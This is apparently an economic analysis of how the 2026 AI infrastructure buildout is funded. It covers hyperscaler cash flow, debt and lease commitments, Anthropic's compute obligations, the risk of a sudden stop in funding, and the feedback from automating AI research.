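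Rising valuations can also make the hyperscalers look richer than they are. Amazon (2026) reported second-quarter net income of $62.6 billion, which included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Amazon can't buy servers with such a gain unless it sells some of its stake or borrows against it. Operating cash flow, the cash a company's business brings in before capex, excludes these gains, so it is a better guide to what the company can afford.

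### Free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026

Three of the four biggest spenders paid more for equipment and buildings than their operations brought in. The table uses a calculation by the Chinese brokerage CSC Financial, based on the companies' results and published in 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动* (2026).

| July–September 2026, $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capex paid in cash | Free cash flow |
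|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 33.9 | −1.2 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
| Total | 175.5 | 200.5 | −25.0 |

The companies don't all define free cash flow this way. Meta also subtracts repayments on finance leases, so it reported minus $2.12 billion (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026). Amazon's headline figure of minus $42.4 billion covers twelve months, in which operations brought in $168.3 billion (third-quarter release, 2026). The table omits Oracle because its fiscal quarters end in August and November.

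A year earlier, the same four companies had about $63 billion left over after a quarter's capex. Since then, their quarterly capex has risen by about $104 billion and their operating cash flow by about $16 billion, so the added cash flow covered less than a sixth of the added spending. They covered the rest by using up their earlier surplus, drawing on savings and raising outside money. Alphabet, for example, sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

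Not all of the deterioration comes from AI. Meta (2026) reported that its operating income fell by 37% even though revenue rose by 26%, but billions of dollars in legal settlements contributed to the fall (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Microsoft still had enough cash to return $10.2 billion to its shareholders in the quarter, money it could spend on data centers instead if it had to.

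### How much of the cash comes from AI

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure had combined revenue of $109.9 billion in the quarter, 56% more than a year earlier. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, while Azure's grew by 48% to $33.2 billion and AWS's by 39% to $46 billion. These totals are the closest public measure of the hyperscalers' AI revenue, but they also include storage, databases and ordinary servers, which customers rented long before the boom. Google Cloud's total also includes sales of complete systems built around its own AI chips, which bring in money once rather than every month as rentals do.

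The older businesses are still very large. Search brought Alphabet $63.35 billion, about twice as much as its cloud business (凤凰网, *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧*, 2026). Meta has no comparable cloud business and got $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in revenue from advertising. Azure accounted for a little over a third of Microsoft's $92.3 billion in revenue (Xinhua, *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct*, 2026). Amazon earned $17.8 billion of its operating profit from AWS and $10.3 billion from the segments that contain its stores. Much of that $10.3 billion probably came from its $19.6 billion in advertising sales (Xinhua, *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines*, 2026), since advertising usually earns far higher margins than retail.

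A rough calculation indicates how much the buildout depends on these older businesses. If the three cloud businesses keep half of their revenue as cash before capex, that would be $55 billion for the quarter, about a third of the $167 billion that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft spent on capex. Half is a plausible but uncertain assumption. AWS and Google Cloud reported operating profits of 39% and 36% of sales, and adding back depreciation, which uses no cash in the current year, would raise both percentages. If the cloud businesses kept 60% of their revenue, the cash would cover about 40% of capex.

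This estimate counts all cloud income as AI income, which overstates how much of the investment AI pays for. It also counts warehouses and offices as AI investment, which understates it. Under either assumption about margins, AI services don't yet come close to paying for the buildout.

AI also brings in money through companies' older businesses, such as advertising, but they don't report that revenue separately. Nearly 10 million advertisers use Meta's generative AI tools to make advertisements. Meta calculated that advertisers who followed its AI assistant's suggestions got almost 5% more sales or other customer actions at the same cost per action, and spent 9% more on advertising. The assistant may not have caused the whole difference, because advertisers who follow its suggestions may have been keener to begin with. But if even a few percent of Meta's and Google's advertising revenue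 depends on recent AI, that share amounts to several billion dollars a quarter.

Splitting the cash by source matters because one source can shrink without the others. Advertising could fund the data centers through a year of disappointing AI sales. In a recession, advertising revenue could fall and the buildout would lose part of its funding, even if demand for AI held up.

### An illustration of self-funded growth

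Hypothetical round numbers make it easier to see what it would take for AI revenue to cover AI investment.

A hypothetical industry owns compute that cost $1,000 billion and lasts five years, so it must spend $200 billion a year on replacement. Its annual revenue is $500 billion, and after paying for power, staff and other running costs it keeps 50% as cash, or $250 billion. Replacement takes $200 billion of that, and the remaining $50 billion enlarges the stock by 5%. If the industry wants the stock to grow by 60%, it needs $600 billion for new capacity as well as $200 billion for replacement. Its own cash covers $250 billion of that $800 billion, and the other $550 billion must come from elsewhere.

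The same calculation as a formula is:

self-funded growth = (cash margin × revenue ÷ stock) − (1 ÷ years of life)

With the numbers above, self-funded growth is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.05. Replacement takes most of the cash, so small changes in the inputs have a large effect. If the margin falls from 50% to 40%, or if the equipment lasts four years instead of five, self-funded growth drops to zero. Short equipment lives are a real risk for the hyperscalers, since about three-quarters of Microsoft's recent capex went to chips and other short-lived equipment.

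Growth alone doesn't close the funding gap. If the stock of equipment grows by 60% and revenue keeps pace, the industry needs $880 billion of outside money the following year instead of $550 billion. The industry would have to earn 80 cents of cash a year for each dollar of equipment, instead of 25 cents, to fund 60% growth itself. At a 50% margin, the original stock would need to bring in $1,600 billion of revenue.

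Chips keep improving, so a self-funding industry could expand its computing capacity much faster than 5% a year. But better chips also let competitors rent out compute at lower prices, which reduces what older chips can earn and might push the margin below 50%.

### The productivity gain that the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter instead ask how much more productive AI must become to justify the planned spending. They assume that the companies are trying to maximize value and that their last dollar of investment just earns its cost. They can then infer from the size of the spending how large a gain the companies expect.

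In the model, the AI sector's output depends on its capital K and its productivity z:

output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

A company keeps adding capital until the yield on the last dollar equals the return that investors require plus depreciation. With this formula, the best amount of capital is proportional to productivity, so if productivity doubles, the company should own twice as much capital. The required return affects the best amount, but it cancels out of the ratio between the amounts before and after a jump in productivity.

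Wachter and Wachter first estimated how much capital the five hyperscalers owned before the boom. Capex in 2022 was $155 billion. If that spending only offset depreciation of 25% a year, the initial stock was $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. They then added up actual and expected capex from 2024 to 2027, which comes to $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times the initial stock.

Now let x be the factor by which productivity, and therefore the desired stock, has risen. In the first year, depreciation leaves 0.75 of the original stock, so the companies must buy x − 0.75 times that stock to reach their target. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new stock. Together:

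3.95 = (x − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25x = 1.75x − 0.75

In the model, the solution is a productivity gain of x ≈ 2.7, which raises the AI sector's yearly output from about $870 billion to $2,340 billion once the companies have installed the extra capital. If the gain is smaller, some of the investment will earn less than it cost to finance.

In the model, Wachter and Wachter gave 2029 and 2030 each a 50% chance of another jump by the same factor. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so the resulting probabilities are not evidence-based forecasts.

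| Scenario | Further jumps by 2030 | Assumed probability | AI capital after 2030, $ billion | Yearly replacement, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 1,763 | 441 |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 4,745 | 1,186 |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 12,769 | 3,192 |

The extra growth in GDP by 2030 ranges from 5 percentage points in the moderate scenario to 58 in the singularity scenario, though the paper's introduction gives the upper end as about 40. AI's share of the economy ranges from 8% to 39%. Even the lowest scenario is far more optimistic than estimates that economists build up from individual work tasks. Daron Acemoglu, for instance, expected AI to raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% over ten years.

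In the moderate scenario, the companies' investment is profitable because productivity rises 2.7-fold, yet annual investment eventually falls by 60%, from $1,090 billion in 2027 to $441 billion. By then the companies have built the capacity that the first jump in productivity justified and only need to replace it. Apollo's budget fell for much the same reason, once the expensive construction was over. In this model, spending stays above a trillion dollars a year only if AI makes another leap.

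### How far to trust the inference

The factor of 2.7 depends heavily on spending that hasn't happened yet, because the estimate for 2027 makes up 44% of the four-year total. If capex in 2027 equalled the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the same formula would give 2.4. The starting stock matters even more. If half of the 2022 capex went to ordinary business and that spending continued unchanged, removing it from every year would raise the factor to about 4.4. It is fairly safe to conclude that the companies must expect a large gain, but the second digit of the factor means little.

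A more basic limitation is that investment shows what managers believe, and many managers can be wrong at the same time. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and cite the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers then needed. If AI proves less useful than managers expect, customers won't pay for more of it, and some of the investment will lose money.

Managers may also spend heavily without expecting the industry as a whole to earn enough, because if the winner takes most of the market, each company can invest as if it will win, even though they can't all be right. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company separately, assuming it expected to be the only survivor. The required gain ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so every company still needs a large improvement to justify its own spending.

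That addresses the worry that several companies are each investing because they expect to win, but not the worry that they are investing out of fear. Alphabet earns more than $60 billion a quarter from search. If its managers think a rival's AI could take a large part of that business, spending heavily on AI is rational even when the new equipment adds nothing to Alphabet's present income, because it could prevent a loss. In the model, the same spending would count as a sign that AI has become more productive. Defensive spending can last as long as the threat does, but it depends on having an older business to protect, and it raises costs across the industry without necessarily adding to revenue.

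The true gain in productivity could also be larger than the spending implies. Cautious managers may invest less than they should, and companies with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high.

Sales figures are a useful check because they don't depend on managers' beliefs about the future. If the three cloud businesses kept growing by 56% a year, their revenue would multiply by 2.7 in a little over two years, so recent sales are compatible with the gain Wachter and Wachter infer. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would almost double its revenue. But revenue is weaker evidence than profit, particularly where the buyers are AI developers spending their investors' money.

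### Funding without a vote

The best argument that the surge will last is that customers keep funding it. Unlike NASA, which needed political approval for its budget every year, AWS can fund more capacity with what its customers pay. Because that money comes from many customers, no single official can cut it off by changing priorities.

At the third quarter's rate, the four companies in the cash-flow table generate about $700 billion a year from operations, close to the $720–740 billion they planned to spend in 2026. If outside funding disappeared, they could keep investing at nearly the present level as long as shareholders accepted very small payouts and advertising income held up, but they couldn't keep increasing their spending. Wachter and Wachter's estimates of spending by the same four companies add up to $985 billion in 2027. Even if operating cash grew by another 10%, the companies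 would have to find roughly $210 billion elsewhere.

This argument strongly supports the view that spending will stay high, but only weakly supports the view that it will keep growing. It also applies to the hyperscalers, which can draw on several businesses, while a frontier developer has much less to fall back on.

Most of Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, while the company owes much of its future compute payments regardless of how much it sells. In June 2026 its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of sales at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Such contracts would make its revenue steadier but lower its prices.

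Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower third quarter to several models that users disliked and to a strong new model from OpenAI. When a business switches from Claude to an OpenAI model, Anthropic loses revenue but the industry doesn't. Amazon may not lose any either, because it sells both companies' models through Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years and thinks most companies will use several. That would suit a cloud company, but developers would have customers who can easily compare prices and switch.

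Price cuts are more dangerous to the surge as a whole because they can reduce customers' total spending. Bedrock processed almost 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, while the largest American companies spent nearly seven times as much on it. The two figures cover different groups of customers, but they suggest that the average price of a token fell by more than half. So far, usage has grown fast enough to keep spending rising despite lower prices.

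According to its first-half accounts, Anthropic had $4.2 billion left after paying for compute but before paying salaries. A price cut of about 26% would have eliminated that if usage hadn't changed. Lower prices would probably have attracted more usage, though, and each extra sale would still have been profitable, since serving customers took only 15% of revenue. If the extra sales hadn't made up for the price cut, Anthropic could have saved the most by cutting research compute, which made up 80% of its compute costs. It could then have kept selling Claude at a profit while spending much less on developing its successors.

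## Borrowing, long contracts and the risk of a sudden stop

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta can't fund the expected growth in their investment from operating cash alone, and frontier developers depend even more on outside money. Investors and lenders therefore have some of the power over AI spending that Congress had over Apollo.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half from outside finance, mostly debt. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports a similar split in Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2025–2028. The bank expected about $800 billion of private credit, $200 billion of corporate debt and $150 billion of structured finance, which packages claims on data center income for sale to investors.

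Bond borrowing has already overtaken that forecast. Hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion for AI in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Together, the two years would come to about twice what Morgan Stanley expected over four, though the totals aren't strictly comparable because some of these bonds may replace older debt.

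### How outside money enters

Private credit is lending by investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. A hyperscaler can borrow from these funds directly, but more often it works with them through a project company, a separate business that owns one data center and borrows against its future rent. The hyperscaler typically holds a minority stake and signs a long lease, and it may guarantee part of the debt. It pays rent for years instead of a large sum at the start, and most of the debt stays out of its accounts. The BIS analysis calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler's obligations work much like debt.

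| Source of money | Who provides it | What they get back | What happens if they lose confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | Insurers, pension funds and other investors | Interest, then repayment on a fixed date | Old bonds stay in place, but new ones cost more |
| Share sales | Shareholders | Part ownership | The same number of new shares raises less |
| Private credit | Investment funds | Interest | Funds lend less or ask for more security |
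| Leases | Data center owners | Rent | Owners stop building new sites |
| Project companies | Outside owners and lenders | Income from one site's rent | New projects need more of the owners' own money |

Meta is now using almost all of these. In October 2026 it announced plans to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to Reuters' *Meta to raise up to $95 billion in equity* (2026). It planned to raise about $35 billion from common stock and preferred shares that holders can convert into common stock. It planned to sell the other $60 billion gradually at market prices, after a new class of non-voting shares starts trading in early 2027. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, the largest on record (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

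Frontier developers also benefit from the hyperscalers' credit. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh doubts they could support large data center loans on their own. Instead, a hyperscaler signs the lease that satisfies the lenders and then rents compute to the developer. The hyperscaler, whose promise to pay the lease backs the loan, relies in turn on the developer's promise to pay for the compute.

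Some borrowers now also offer their chips as security, much as airlines do with aircraft. But a chip may lose most of its value within a few years, while an aircraft can fly for decades. A lender who seized chips from a failed borrower would probably have to sell them when other owners were selling too.

### Meta's Hyperion data center

Hyperion, a 2-gigawatt data center that Meta plans to open in 2029, will cost about $30 billion to build. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta, at first the sole owner, sold 80% of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint company, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. Lenders are therefore providing about 90% of the money, compared with the usual 70–80% for such projects.

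Meta will be the only tenant. It will pay rent to Beignet, which will use the money to pay its lenders until the debt ends in 2049. Lenders wanted a tenant for 20 years, but Meta didn't want to commit for that long when the technology changes so fast. They agreed on five successive four-year leases. At each renewal date, Meta may give up all or part of the site.

A guarantee protects the lenders if Meta leaves. Beignet would offer the property for sale, and Meta would pay the difference if the price fell short of an agreed minimum. For example, if the minimum at the time were $20 billion and the best offer were $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion.

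Because of the guarantee, the rating agency Standard & Poor's rated Beignet's debt only one notch below Meta's own. Lenders still asked for 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on an ordinary bond. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta will pay more than $5 billion extra over the life of the debt, through higher rent.

He argues that Meta accepted this to limit what appears on its balance sheet. Investors value it more like a fast-growing software company than an owner of infrastructure, and a lower valuation could cost it far more than $5 billion. This is plausible, but part of the $5 billion also pays for the right to leave every four years, which an ordinary bond wouldn't have given Meta.

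Under American accounting rules, neither the future rent nor the guarantee appears on Meta's balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that one of the two is certain to become a liability, though Meta could leave and owe nothing if the site sold for enough. But a high price would mean that data centers were scarce, which would give Meta good reason to stay. Meta is most likely to leave when demand is weak, which is also when the guarantee would cost the most.

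The $30 billion probably doesn't include most of the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. At that rate, a site ten times as large would cost $26 billion for the facility and power infrastructure and $56 billion for computing equipment. If that sum excludes most of the chips, Beignet's lenders are financing the part of the data center that lasts longest, which makes a 20-year loan easier to justify. Meta takes the risk that its chips become obsolete. The lenders still face some risk that the building does, because later chips may need more power or cooling than it can supply.

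### Commitments on and off the balance sheet

Hyperion is one of many such arrangements. The rating agency Moody's, whose figures Van Nieuwerburgh cites, found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments in early 2026, of which about $660 billion was not on their balance sheets. A company normally records a lease when it can start using the property, so a construction boom creates a large backlog of unrecorded leases.

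In November 2026, the Bank of England made a broader estimate of slightly more than $4 trillion, which included the hyperscalers' existing debt as well as leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). The total covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX (Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026).

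The companies will receive chips, electricity and buildings for most of the $4 trillion, and they may never have to pay out on the guarantees, so the total is not an expected loss. It also overlaps with the capex forecasts. An order for chips counts as a commitment from the day the company signs it and as capex once the chips arrive, so adding the two figures would count the same chips twice.

Even so, the total is a better guide than reported debt to how much the companies have promised to spend. At the end of September Meta had $80.9 billion of long-term debt and slightly more than that in cash and securities, so by the usual measure it had no net debt. But Reuters also reports that Meta has committed to about $825 billion of future spending, which is more than six years of its operating cash flow at the third quarter's rate.

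### Anthropic's fixed payments and flexible customers

Anthropic has even larger commitments relative to its size. The latest total, from an amended filing of November 10, is $900.9 billion (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). It consists of purchase contracts and leases, mostly for compute and supporting infrastructure, with payments spread very unevenly over 19 years.

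| Period | Commitments, $ billion | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

Some of the $900.9 billion is less binding than the rest. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) breaks down the slightly lower total from a filing eight days earlier. About $213.8 billion, or 24%, was in agreements that a party could end or that were still conditional, for example on the supplier finding the money to build. However, these agreements made up only 6% of the payments in the first twelve months. With some exceptions, Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon $110 billion over the life of their contracts, whether or not it uses the capacity.

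The total may also be too low, because it leaves out $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

By June, Anthropic's customers had promised only about $10.8 billion in return, and most can still leave at short notice. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of $67.8 billion. That is less than the $70.7 billion of commitments for the next twelve months, which don't include salaries. Anthropic's full accounts showed an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, which the company blamed mainly on the cost of extra short-term compute and on non-cash accounting charges.

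Anthropic can therefore meet its commitments out of revenue only if it keeps growing. It is doing so easily so far, since revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter alone. If growth stopped, the commitments would exceed revenue by about $3 billion in the first year and $49 billion a year after that, or roughly $160 billion in total by the end of 2030. The company held $131 billion before its share sale, by Mowshowitz's count, and the sale added $81.3 billion. It could therefore survive several years of flat revenue if it kept its other costs down.

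A fall in revenue would be much more serious. If sales halved and stayed there, the same savings would run out in about three years, and sooner because Anthropic would also have to pay its staff. Lenders and shareholders would see this coming and might refuse to provide new money long before then.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile, a level it expects to beat nine times out of ten.

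The rule is sensible, but outsiders can't check the forecast behind it. He also described the rule before Anthropic signed some of its largest contracts, including the April 2026 deal with Amazon.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

In that deal, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years (inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*). People call such deals circular because part of the supplier's money can come back to it as sales.

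Circular deals have a reasonable purpose. A young company may need large amounts of compute before its customers have paid for it, and the supplier often understands the product better than a bank. Anthropic doesn't have to repay money it receives for shares. If Anthropic does well, Amazon gains a large customer and a valuable stake.

Amazon's investments can also pay for only part of the contract. Even if Anthropic spent all $33 billion on Amazon's cloud, it would still need about $67 billion from customers or other investors, so the deal doesn't create $100 billion of artificial demand.

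The larger danger is that a supplier that owns shares in its customer is hurt twice if the customer does badly. Amazon's cloud business and its stake in Anthropic are meant to support each other, but if businesses stopped buying Claude, Amazon would lose cloud sales and its Anthropic shares would fall in value.

Guarantees can have the same effect. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from capefearadvisors, a project company that leases Google's AI chips to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom might have to pay the lenders just as its own orders were falling. The newsletter had to piece the arrangement together from four other companies' filings, which suggests how hard it is for investors to see who would bear a loss.

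The chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom also considered buying up to $5 billion of Meta's new shares, about a seventh of the $35 billion that Meta initially offered. Meta could easily have found other buyers for that amount. A smaller company that relied on its suppliers for most of its funding would be in a weaker position, because in a slump the suppliers would have the least to invest.

### How a sudden stop would unfold

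A sudden stop is a rapid withdrawal of outside funding that forces borrowers to cut spending at once. Economists first used the term for countries that foreign lenders stopped funding. In AI, disappointing revenue at a few large developers could cause one, as could higher interest rates, even if AI sold well.

Interest rates are already a concern. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, found government bond yields near their highest for two decades in several advanced economies. Conflict in the Middle East had raised energy prices, which in turn raised expected interest rates. The report added that AI investment may itself be pushing up interest rates worldwide, because it competes with other borrowers for the same savings. If so, the surge could make its own funding more expensive.

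Lenders would respond by charging more and lending a smaller share of each project's cost. On a $27 billion loan, an extra percentage point of interest costs $270 million a year, which a profitable project could probably bear. The smaller share matters more. An investor with $9 billion of its own money can build $90 billion of data centers if lenders supply 90% of the cost, but only $30 billion if they supply 70%. Two-thirds of the construction then can't go ahead, even though the investor has lost no money.

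Companies would probably finish most sites that were nearly complete, because a half-built data center earns nothing. They would cancel or delay projects that hadn't started. Hyperscalers might also move work from rented data centers to their own. The owners of rented sites would then lose tenants before the hyperscalers had much spare capacity.

Chip orders would fall next. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that each canceled 200-megawatt campus removes $5.6 billion of equipment orders, about two-thirds of the project's cost. Orders can also fall sharply while the stock of compute is still growing quickly. The hypothetical industry used earlier spends $800 billion a year to replace old equipment and expand its compute by 60%. If it decides to expand by 30% instead, its purchases drop to $500 billion, and suppliers lose 38% of their sales.

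Suppliers' shares would fall on such news, and investors would probably sell shares in hyperscalers and developers too. Lower share prices reduce what a company can raise by selling stock. If Meta's shares fell by a quarter, for example, the shares it hoped to sell for $60 billion would bring in $45 billion. Suppliers would also have less to invest in their customers. Investors who had bought shares with borrowed money might have to sell quickly, which would push prices down further.

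Lenders would then face weaker borrowers, and the data centers and chips securing their loans would be worth less, so they would tighten their terms again. According to the BIS analysis, trouble could spread at this stage if project companies were unable to refinance their debt, private credit funds all pulled back together, or guarantees fell due. Banks would be involved too, because they provide credit lines to the project companies.

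A funding shortage could hurt developers even if their customers stayed. Some of Anthropic's suppliers depend on outside money to buy chips and build data centers, and Anthropic warns in its filing that they may deliver late or not at all if funding becomes scarce. Anthropic would then have less compute to sell and would grow more slowly, although it would also avoid some of its payments.

The hyperscalers' long-term debt would slow this process. Most of the bonds they issued in 2025 run for more than five years, and bondholders can sell them but normally can't demand early repayment. A sudden stop would therefore cut off new borrowing without forcing early repayment of much existing debt, so it would affect the growth of spending most. Chip orders could easily fall more steeply than NASA's appropriation, which never dropped by more than 13% in one year after Apollo's peak.

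### The sell-off of November 2026

A fall in share prices recently tested part of this chain. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, dropped 3.7% on Friday, November 20, and closed more than 10% below its October high, according to *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite, which gives more weight to technology companies, fell 5.3%. Chip makers such as Nvidia, Micron and Broadcom fell the most, and the main indexes in Japan and South Korea each lost more than 5%.

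Investors doubted that AI companies' valuations and heavy spending were justified. Some also worried about the midterm elections, in which candidates had called for slower data center construction. The Nasdaq 100, a narrower index, had its worst week since March 2020 (IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears*, 2026).

Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value that week, though prices had partly recovered by November 26. This figure is unrelated to the Bank of England's $4 trillion of commitments. A fall in share price makes shareholders poorer but doesn't immediately reduce the company's cash.

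Anthropic went public in the same week. Its shares closed 17% above the offering price on November 19, their first day of trading, even as American indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell 9.1% the next day, to about 6% above the offering price. Investors were clearly willing to put a record sum into an AI developer in a falling market. But Anthropic is one of the best-known companies in the field, and it completed the sale just before the worst day of the week.

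The evidence from credit markets was more mixed. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had made the sell-off worse by reducing their borrowing, but that it had done little damage to wider markets. Lower-rated companies linked to AI had to pay a larger premium over safe interest rates. So far, then, lenders have become more selective but have not stopped lending. Data center builders with weak credit would be the first unable to borrow, while Microsoft or Alphabet probably still could.

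### Reasons to expect lenders to stay

In January 2026, three economists writing for the Bank for International Settlements judged that the risks to the economy and the financial system appeared moderate (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026, *Financing the AI boom*). Their view is not necessarily the bank's. They added that the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations, and that share prices had run far ahead of what debt markets implied.

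The hyperscalers' strong finances support the moderate view. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together produce about $700 billion of operating cash a year, so they can pay interest on far more debt than they have. If AI earns less than expected, they can still repay lenders from their older businesses, whereas a railway or telephone company usually had to build its network before it earned much.

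Demand is another reason for confidence, since Microsoft and AWS are still selling capacity as fast as they can add it. A shortage can reduce the effect of tighter credit. If one company cancels an order for chips, another that has been waiting may take them, and the supplier loses only part of its backlog.

But capacity can be sold out because a few developers have ordered a lot of it. Their orders reflect what they expect to sell in several years, as well as what their customers buy today. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that hyperscalers depend on a fairly small number of such companies. Full data centers are good evidence of strong demand now, but much weaker evidence of demand in 2029, when Hyperion is due to open.

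The January judgment is also almost a year old. Since then, expected bond issuance has tripled from the 2025 level reported by the BIS, three of the four largest spenders have had negative free cash flow in at least one quarter, and Anthropic has signed several of its largest contracts. In November the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and concluded that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to others. It still considered the British financial system resilient.

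These two assessments are more compatible than they look. A central bank mainly wants to know whether banks and markets would keep working after a shock. If losses fell on shareholders and private credit funds, the banks might remain sound, and a central bank could fairly call the risk moderate even though AI companies could lose much of their funding. Neither institution estimated how likely that loss of funding is.

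### How contracts work in a downturn

Long contracts make a quick collapse in spending less likely. An agency could close a wartime research project by not renewing a six-month contract. Anthropic, by contrast, must pay for most of next year's compute even if its sales disappoint, and Amazon and Google can rely on that income when they order chips. A brief market scare probably wouldn't change these payments.

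But a company with fixed bills can't cut them when its income falls. Suppose a developer has revenue of $70 billion and pays $50 billion for compute and $15 billion for everything else. The table shows its profit if revenue falls or rises by 20%, first with a fixed compute bill and then with one proportional to revenue.

| Compute contract | Profit if revenue falls to $56 billion | Profit at $70 billion | Profit if revenue rises to $84 billion |
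|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bill | −$9 billion | $5 billion | $19 billion |
| Bill that follows revenue | $1 billion | $5 billion | $9 billion |

Developers sign fixed contracts partly to secure scarce capacity and partly because these contracts are better for them in a boom. In a slump, a fixed contract turns a small profit into a large loss, which the developer has to cover from savings or new funding just when investors have become more cautious.

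A flexible contract shifts the risk to the supplier. Anthropic rents compute from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If demand fell, Anthropic could end the agreement and stop paying. SpaceX would then lose $15 billion in yearly revenue and have to find another customer for two large groups of data centers, probably at a lower price.

A contract also protects a supplier only if the customer can pay. If Anthropic ran short of money, Google and Amazon could insist on full payment and risk bankrupting it, or accept lower or later payments. They would probably compromise in most cases, since a bankrupt customer pays little and Amazon would also lose much of its investment. But a supplier that has borrowed against the full rent still owes its lenders the original amount. The more companies in the chain rely on debt, the less able each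 is to accept reduced or late payments from its customers.

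## Whether automation can make AI investment sustain itself

Lenders and shareholders pay for AI equipment in the hope that it will earn much more later, partly because AI itself will raise the return. Each new rocket in the Saturn program took another round of human engineering and another government appropriation. AI models, however, now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and customers pay to use the models. If AI did enough of the work and brought in enough money, the investment surge could sustain its own growth.

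### Three feedbacks

In the research automation loop, AI does part of AI research, which improves AI and so speeds up further research. The loop improves software, which here means algorithms, training data and the code that trains and runs models. It can move quickly because a company can use an improved model to help develop the next one almost at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if AI matched expert researchers at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands of people such companies now employ.

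AI could also help design chips, run factories and build data centers, so that each dollar buys more compute. In the hypothetical industry described earlier, halving the price of equipment would let the same cash expand capacity by 30% a year instead of 5%, as long as rents did not fall. But this production loop is slow, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

Automation in the rest of the economy can help sustain AI investment through customers' spending. An insurer that hands more of its claims work to AI has reason to pay more for it, which gives AI companies more money to reinvest. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider it obvious that this loop already operates at individual AI companies, which can afford more chips as they grow. AI's measured contribution to national output is still small.

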